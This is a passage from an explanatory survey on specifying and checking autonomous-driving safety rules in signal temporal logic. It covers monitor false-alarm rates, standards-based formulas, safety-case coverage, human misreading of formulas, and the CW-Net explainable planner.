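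Using 100 steps is also a compromise. With 50 steps, prediction was perfect in the traffic-cone task, but the researchers suspect this may leave too little time to avoid the crash.

### How often an alarm is real

As with the crosswalk rule, even an accurate monitor raises many false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose we divide driving into short windows and danger occurs in 1 of every 1,000. The monitor detects 99 per cent of the dangerous windows and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the safe ones. In 100,000 windows, there are 100 dangerous ones, and the monitor catches 99. It also raises 999 false alarms in the 99,900 safe windows. The share of real alarms is

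99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

The same monitor looks very different if danger is more common:

| Windows with danger | Real alarms in 100,000 windows | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 in 100 | 16,830 | 830 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

The first row has the same proportion of dangerous cases as the test runs in the following task. In those runs, 53 alarms were real and made up 95 per cent of all alarms, which implies about 3 false alarms among 331 safe runs, or 0.9 per cent. If the monitor kept these rates where only 1 window in 1,000 was dangerous, about 8 per cent of its alarms would be real, and it would still miss 23 of every 100 dangerous windows.

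How much false alarms matter depends on what the car does after one. With two-second windows, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means about 18 false alarms an hour. Passengers might accept that if the car only slows slightly, but if it brakes hard each time, the monitor could cause rear-end crashes. Requiring three alarms in a row would cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million only if the errors were independent. They usually aren't, because a dark van that triggers a false alarm in one image will still be there in the next.

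### Formulas written from a standard

A learned monitor needs labelled runs, but engineers can also start from a published description of danger and check it against recordings. ISO 34502, an international standard for testing automated driving, lists 24 kinds of motorway situation in which another vehicle creates a hazard. Each combines one of three types of road section, one of two manoeuvres by the tested car, and one of four by the other vehicle, such as cutting in. In *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024) wrote each situation as an STL formula in which the two vehicles begin at a safe distance and danger then arises in a specified way.

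They define danger as a gap smaller than the RSS safe distance, with settings that roughly match the German rule of thumb that a driver at 100 kilometres per hour should leave 50 metres. A debugging tool showed that an earlier definition was too loose by generating an example that satisfied the formula even though the vehicles were too far apart to affect each other.

The researchers then checked seven of the formulas on drone recordings of German motorways. In 32,398 recorded pairs of cars, a safe gap became a dangerous one. A strict reading of the standard matched 74.2 per cent of these pairs, so it misses about a quarter of the situations the standard seems meant to include. A broader reading matched 96.1 per cent. For example, it also counted a car as "accelerating" if its speed was rising but still below the other car's. The formulas never matched a pair without danger, but this follows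 from their definitions, since every formula contains the same condition that the researchers used to select the pairs.

### Formulas written by a regulator

*SAFE-SMART* (Sanano, An and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure in which a regulator writes safety rules as STL formulas and checks them against recorded runs of a policy, without seeing the policy's inner workings. The designers use the results to change the policy's training, and the regulator checks it again. The "regulator" is a role in the procedure, not an actual authority. The driving test used the video game Mario Kart on an empty track.

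One rule required the car to return within 60 steps whenever it left the track. Before retraining, 8 of 100 runs satisfied it, and afterwards 99 did. But the worst violation was equally severe in both sets of runs, with a robustness of −19. A safety case would need to include both the success rate and the worst robustness, because even a rare violation could be fatal.

The improvement shows that a regulator's formulas can guide training. But as in Bouchard's tests, the same rules were used to guide the training and to measure its success, so the result provides no evidence about anything the rules leave out.

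### From a rule to a safety case

Suppose a company argues that its car can safely turn left in cities because no simulated drive breaks its collision rule. The argument depends on several things the rule doesn't provide.

The simulated drives have to cover the situations that the car will meet. Corso and Kochenderfer leave good coverage to future work, and their program returns only the description with the best score. Crash statistics offer one way to measure coverage. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write STL formulas from descriptions of crash types. A program then changes recorded or generated traffic until it satisfies the formula. The US road safety regulator lists 37 crash types, of which 23 involve another road user and suit this approach. The public data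 could represent 16 of these, and the method produced at least one valid scene for 11, which account for 46.9 per cent of all crashes.

That is broad coverage for an automatic method, but one scene per type is a weak standard. The missing types include those in which a parked vehicle creates the hazard. The percentages also describe crashes in ordinary traffic, and autonomous cars may have a different mix of crashes.

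Coverage can also look complete because the attributes used to describe situations leave out something important. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) selected 100 driving scenes to represent 3,232 combinations of manoeuvres and positions. Every combination differs from at least one selected scene in at most two of seven attributes. But turn signals aren't among the attributes, and a single misleading signal was enough to cause nearly every collision in Corso and Kochenderfer's main example.

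The simulation also has to match real driving conditions. In the second pedestrian test, the collision happened only with a constant error of 0.26 metres per second in the pedestrian's measured speed. The model treats sensor errors as independent from one step to the next, which makes a constant error extremely unlikely. But a badly calibrated sensor can easily produce a constant error, so the simulation may greatly understate the risk of this collision. Sanano and colleagues saw a milder mismatch when they moved a navigation policy from simulation to a small wheeled robot, which turned more often than it had in simulation.

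A monitor can fail together with the system it checks if both rely on the same sensor. One monitor counts pixels from the camera that also steers the car. If low sun blinds that camera, the car may lose its way just when the monitor loses the data it needs to detect the error. Nesterini and colleagues assume noise-free sensors and leave noisy ones to later work. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) describes newer camera monitors that estimate the margins of safety conditions directly and attach conformal guarantees to them. Engineers can change the formula without retraining the monitor. The tests included real Waymo recordings. The guarantees still require new images to resemble the calibration images, just as a solver's proof about a decision tree assumes that the tree receives correct inputs.

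### Getting the requirement right

A car can pass every test of a badly chosen requirement. Changing only the definition of danger can greatly change the evidence. Reimann and colleagues cite counts by Schneider and colleagues, who searched the same motorway recordings for dangerous cut-ins using two definitions. They found 144 when danger meant less than four seconds to a collision at current speeds, and 7,219 when it meant following less than two seconds behind. Someone has to choose between these definitions, because the recordings don't show which is right.

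One way to check formulas is to compare them with people's judgements. Chang and colleagues wrote 19 driving rules, ranked them by importance, and used most of them to choose the better of two possible drives. The rules' choices agreed with the majority of human judges about 81 per cent of the time, while a typical judge agreed with the majority about 84 per cent of the time. Small changes in wording affected these choices, 69 of which changed when the rule about staying on the correct side of the road applied to the car's centre instead of its whole outline. Agreement with human judges is limited evidence of safety, because people can share a mistaken view of what is dangerous.

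Another safeguard is to judge the results with something other than the formula that produced them. Zeng and colleagues used separate programs to check whether a generated scene was dangerous and whether the tested car could have avoided a collision. In one set of 100 scenes with a braking car ahead, these programs accepted 73, but the STL monitor accepted only 46 of those, a disagreement that the monitor alone would not have revealed.

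### Why a description of past driving is not a requirement

A drive that breaks a requirement is evidence of a fault in the car, whereas one that contradicts a learned description of the car's behavior is evidence that the description is inaccurate. If requirements were treated like learned descriptions, a company could hide a safety problem by rewriting the rule the car broke.

*Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues, 2026) separates a fixed requirement, that a simulated car stays in its lane, from a learned rule describing the conditions under which the car is expected to do so. The learned rule gave the wrong verdict for 27 of 198 runs, so the researchers had eight versions of language models revise it. All eight revisions gave the right verdict for all 198, but they differed from one another, and some added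 limits that neither the data nor the car's intended operating conditions justified. The researchers therefore treat a revised rule as a hypothesis and "not an authorization to broaden the safety envelope".

As with the crosswalk recordings, several rules fit the same data. An engineer who adopted the most permissive one as a requirement could allow speeds that nobody had tested.

A learned warning sign is an even poorer substitute for a requirement. In the car-following task, many black pixels often accompany danger, so a monitor can use the count as a warning. But if an engineer trained the policy to keep the count below 38, it could satisfy the rule by steering away and losing sight of the car ahead, which is also black.

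## Whether people can read and check the rules

An engineer deciding whether to adopt a learned rule as a requirement has to know which drives it allows. Papers on rule learning mostly assume that readers can work this out. Some rely on counting the parts of a rule. Aasi and colleagues favour the formula with the fewest operators, and Yuasa and colleagues score a rule higher if it has fewer conditions. Others add their own paraphrase. Li and colleagues, for example, summarised three different ship rules in one English sentence.

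In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as interpretable, explainable or transparent, and found 25 that claimed people could understand the formulas. Three of the 25 cited social science research in support, but none built that research into its method. None of the 25 asked anyone other than its authors to interpret a formula.

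One formula they quote comes from earlier work by Aasi and colleagues:

(always(470–491) z < 1.69 and always(473–490) v ≥ 3.31)

or

(not always(470–491) z < 1.69 and eventually(473–491) y < 10.54)

This formula is short, with only three different comparisons, and easy to put into words. If z stays below 1.69 from step 470 to step 491, v must stay at or above 3.31 from step 473 to step 490. Otherwise, y must drop below 10.54 at some step from 473 to 491. But this translation doesn't help a reader picture which drives satisfy the formula or see why z should determine which other condition applies.

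### Checking rules for a game of capture the flag

Siu and colleagues then tested people. Participants saw a grid with a blue team, a flag and sometimes red opponents, who never moved. They also saw an STL rule that limited the plans the blue team could follow. To win, blue had to fetch the flag and bring it home without running into red. Participants chose one of three answers:

- The rule is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
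- The rule is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- The rule is invalid, because some plan that satisfies it loses.

The 62 participants included members of the public and researchers recruited from formal methods groups. After a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60. The rules had between 17 and 49 symbols and appeared in one of three formats: the formula itself, an indented English translation, or a decision tree. Participants earned more money for more correct answers.

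On average, they got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the 60 cases were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent.

Participants preferred the English translation but didn't do significantly better with it than with the formula or the tree, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. They made slightly more errors on longer and more deeply nested rules, but the difference wasn't significant. This is weak support for counting operators, and all the rules were short compared with what a car would need.

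People more familiar with formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was only 0.28. The 13 participants who rated themselves most familiar were very confident, and their confidence didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Across all participants, confidence was only 0.09 standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

The most worrying result is that participants were wrong more often than right about rules that allowed blue to lose, although they were mostly right about valid rules. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. An engineer who did the same would approve a braking rule after imagining a single drive in which it works.

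### What training changes

The earlier studies that Siu and colleagues review tested only people with some training. In experiments by Vinter and colleagues on Z, another formal language, years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. Short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly. When a formula referred to familiar things, even trained computer scientists reverted to everyday reasoning. This could be a particular problem for driving rules, because people already have opinions about gaps, speeds and pedestrians. In a class on specification, students recognised 89 per cent of Z's symbols but correctly interpreted only 79 per cent of logical implications and 63 per cent of incomplete operations.

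People seem to do better when they check a formula against a single sequence of events. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), in which students and researchers judged whether a sequence satisfied a formula in linear temporal logic. These students and researchers were right more often than the capture-the-flag participants, but they had only two answers to choose from and all knew the logic. They had more trouble recognising a sequence that violated the formula than one that satisfied it.

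Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to help people check rules better by making them "show their work". Their 55 participants judged ten rules for a simpler game, in which an agent had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming next to an opponent. The rules were longer than before, with 43 to 97 symbols. Two of the three groups had to draw paths before answering. They needed three winning paths that satisfied the rule to answer "valid", or one losing path that satisfied it to answer "invalid". For one of these groups, a monitor also checked that each path satisfied the rule.

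| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No paths required | 62% |
| Paths required, no feedback | 66% |
| Paths required, with feedback from a monitor | 67% |

The differences between the groups were not significant. With only about 15 people per group in the analysis, the data are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 16 points from drawing paths with feedback. All three groups beat the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers, but misjudging a third of the rules would be too high an error rate for an engineer checking safety.

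The design of the exercise may have limited its benefit. A single losing path proves a rule invalid, however many winning paths there are. Someone inclined to answer "valid" could draw three winning paths and never look for a losing one. Asking everyone to search for a losing path first might work better.

### How a paraphrase changes a rule

Even a short rule is easy to paraphrase wrongly if it contains both "always" and "eventually". Suppose a car records the gap to the vehicle ahead once a second, for seven readings, and the rule is

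always(0–4) eventually(0–2) (gap ≥ 14)

At each of the first five readings, the gap must be at least 14 metres either then or at one of the next two readings. In plain English, the gap is never below 14 metres for three readings in a row. Two other sentences sound similar but correspond to different formulas:

| Paraphrase | Formula |
|---|---|
| A. "The gap gets back to 14 metres within two seconds" | eventually(0–2) (gap ≥ 14) |
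| B. "Within two seconds, the gap is back to 14 metres and stays there" | eventually(0–2) always(0–4) (gap ≥ 14) |

Three invented drives show the difference:

| Gap at each reading, in metres | Actual rule | Paraphrase A | Paraphrase B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | violated | satisfied | violated |
| 15, 12, 12, 15, 12, 12, 15 | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| 12, 12, 15, 15, 15, 15, 15 | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |

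Paraphrase A leaves out "always", so a car can satisfy it at the start and then follow too closely for the rest of the drive. Paraphrase B reverses the two operators. A reader who trusts it will expect a steady gap, but under the actual rule a car can be too close at four of the seven readings, as in the middle row. The 12s in that row could be 1s, because the rule sets no minimum gap for those readings.

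These mistakes resemble the ones in *Little Tricky Logic*, whose participants sometimes ignored an "always" or "eventually", or added one that wasn't there. They made many errors when translating English into formulas but did well in the other direction.

*Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) uses the same asymmetry to help people write rules. A language model turns a person's requirement into an STL formula, and a separate step translates the formula back into English without access to the original requirement. The person reads only the English and either accepts it or explains what is wrong. The process can run for up to ten rounds.

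In one example, a parking planner had to become active within two seconds whenever the vehicle reached a parking zone. The first formula was

always(0–2) (in zone → planner active)

The English version revealed the error, since it applied only "throughout the first 2 seconds" of the drive. A vehicle that reached the zone after half a minute would have had no obligation at all, and one that arrived after one second would have had to activate the planner immediately. In the correct formula, the two seconds belong to the response:

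always (in zone → eventually(0–2) planner active)

When an automatic checker replaced the person, the model that did best on the first attempt went from 89 per cent correct formulas to 99.2 per cent accepted formulas. Experts reviewed 634 formulas the checker had accepted and found 629 correct. These are good results, but the checker doesn't have people's bias towards answering "valid". Ye and Yin also ran a test in which the checker wrongly accepted bad formulas at a rate of 10 per cent. For one of the weaker models, the share of accepted formulas rose to 92 per cent, while the share of correct ones fell from 76 to 62.5 per cent. Each wrong acceptance ended the conversation before the model could fix the formula.

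Real users accepted a formula in 202 of 280 sessions. Experts reviewed only the automatic checker's decisions, so their review doesn't show how often users were right to accept a formula. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) takes a related approach, using a language model to explain which part of a requirement each part of the formula represents. The paper also discusses drawing formulas as timelines, which might make it easier to see how "always eventually" differs from "eventually always".

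### A passenger, an engineer and an investigator

How much of this matters depends on who is reading. Suppose a car brakes because it was about to break the 14-metre rule.

A passenger has only a few seconds to read an explanation and wants to know whether something is wrong and what the car will do next. "Too close to the car ahead" may be enough, provided it is the real reason for the car's decision. Adding an exact threshold and time window would only slow the passenger down.

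The engineer needs to know every kind of drive the rule permits, including drives nobody has recorded. In the table, the engineer has to find the case in the middle row, with its repeated close approaches. The two game experiments tested this skill, so their results are most relevant to engineers.

An investigator examining a recorded drive needs to know exactly when the gap fell below 14 metres, for how long, and which version of the rule the car was running. A program can calculate whether the drive satisfied the rule and by what margin, but the investigator must still establish that the measurements were right and that the rule actually controlled the car.

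Passengers may also want to influence how a car drives, and can do so without reading formulas. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, consider formulas in which each clause is weighted by importance. They argue that end users would find these weights hard to interpret, so they show people pairs of simulated drives and ask which they prefer. A program then looks for weights that give the preferred drives higher scores.

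For two clauses joined by "and", the score is the smaller of the weighted margins:

min(w₁r₁, w₂r₂)

Suppose one drive satisfies the two clauses by margins of 1 and 4, and another satisfies both by 2. With equal weights of 1, the first drive scores 1 and the second scores 2. If a passenger prefers the first, the program can lower the second clause's weight to 0.25, so that the first drive still scores 1 but the second scores 0.5. All the weights are positive, so they can't turn a violation into a success. If the formula requires a full stop, a passenger who likes rolling through stop signs can't teach the car to do it. In a pilot study, eight people compared drives at a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. Other preference-learning methods usually led to unsafe selections, but this one didn't.

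### A car that displays its reasons

In September 2026, researchers from MIT and the autonomous vehicle company Motional published CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network), a system designed for people in the car. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes how CW-Net explains a neural planner's decisions while the car is driving. The system uses short labels, or concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", instead of formulas.

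The researchers insert CW-Net into the middle of an existing planner. The first part of the planner still turns sensor data into an internal summary of the scene. CW-Net uses this summary to calculate which concepts are present, and the last part must use those concepts to choose a path. The car can then display the concepts along with its decision. They trained the system on 130 million labelled scenes and designed it to imitate the original planner's driving.

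*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), Motional's own account, reports that the system's driving performance differed by less than 1 per cent from that of leading planners. Tomov, one of the system's developers, calls its explanations causally faithful because the final stage acts only on the concepts. This distinguishes them from a rule fitted to a planner's behaviour afterwards.

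In one road test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed that the cone was the cause. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. The display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that didn't exist.

In the other test, the car repeatedly stopped for a cyclist. The display showed that the planner wasn't taking the cyclist into account, and the safety driver became more careful around cyclists. Later analysis confirmed that the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision and a separate emergency system had stopped the car. A rule learned from recordings of these drives, such as "the car always stops when a cyclist is near", would have fit the recordings perfectly but hidden the planner's fault.

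According to MIT News, the explanations helped safety drivers on a private track predict the car's behaviour more accurately. They also significantly improved predictions in larger online studies, in which people without special expertise saw situations recorded in Las Vegas. Neither institution's account gives the size of the improvement. The planner was an earlier experimental version with known gaps, so the explanations had more faults to reveal than they would have had with a better planner.

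CW-Net is less precise than an STL rule. "Close to cyclist" has no threshold in metres and no time window, so an investigator can't check it against a recording by arithmetic. Another neural network determines whether the label applies, and people can't read the steps the planner takes to turn a set of labels into a path. Liu and colleagues lowered the speed limit for their simulated roadworks by editing one number, which an engineer can't do with CW-Net.

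In return, the labels come from the planner that is driving the car and appear in time to be useful. The researchers also tested them on people, and the test suited the purpose because it measured whether people could predict what the car would do. The published accounts describe no comparison with a simple rule in plain English, so the test doesn't show that people would do better with these labels than with such a rule.

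Drivers also needed time to interpret the probabilities on CW-Net's display, according to The Rundown AI's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, which cites the project's website. According to the website, CW-Net is a proof of concept tested in a limited number of scenarios with one type of planner, and a production version must not distract the driver.

### Rules that a machine can check

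Defenders of formal rules can reply that a computer evaluates an STL formula correctly even if everyone misreads it. A monitor distinguishes "always eventually" from "eventually always", and its accuracy doesn't decline during a long search for violations.

The monitor's code could contain a mistake, but researchers can rule this out for some formulas. *Towards Proved Formal Specification and Verification of STL Operators as Synchronous Observers* (Bellanger, Garoche and colleagues, 2023) presents monitors that return "true", "false" or "not yet known" as a signal arrives, and uses automatic provers to show that each follows the definition of STL. The proofs cover only formulas without nesting, which excludes the 14-metre rule.

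Computers can also compare formulas, much as the solver Z3 checked OGRIT's decision trees. An engineer can test whether rule P guarantees rule Q by having a solver search for a signal that satisfies "P and not Q". If none exists, P guarantees Q. This kind of search is called satisfiability checking. *STLSat* (2026) presents an improved method for it and cites earlier work that used such checks to find formulas that are always true, hold for trivial reasons or contain redundant parts.

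This could catch the errors in the paraphrases above. A solver asked for a drive that satisfies the 14-metre rule but violates the formula for paraphrase B could return the middle row of the table. It would find nothing if asked for the reverse, which proves that paraphrase B is stricter than the rule. Someone still has to translate the paraphrase into a formula, but the result is a list of gaps that an engineer can judge without knowing logic.

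STL Debugger, the tool Reimann and colleagues used to refine their motorway formulas, gives users similar examples to judge. The researchers, who have backgrounds in logic, found it useful.

STL rules therefore keep much of their value for engineers and investigators because machines can check them. A monitor can raise alarms, a test program can sort thousands of simulated drives, and an investigator can determine exactly whether a recorded drive followed a rule, all without anyone having to interpret the formula. Machine checking is less useful to a passenger, who needs an explanation that makes sense immediately.

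A computer also can't determine whether a rule is the right one. It could have answered every question in the capture-the-flag experiment, because winning the game has an exact definition. Hurley and colleagues point out that winning is a substitute for intentions that are harder to write down, such as completing a task safely or watching out for cyclists. They cite the safety researcher Leveson, who observed that nearly all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements rather than from errors in carrying them out. For the 14-metre rule, a solver can generate a drive in which the gap repeatedly shrinks to 1 metre, but a person has to decide that the rule should forbid it.
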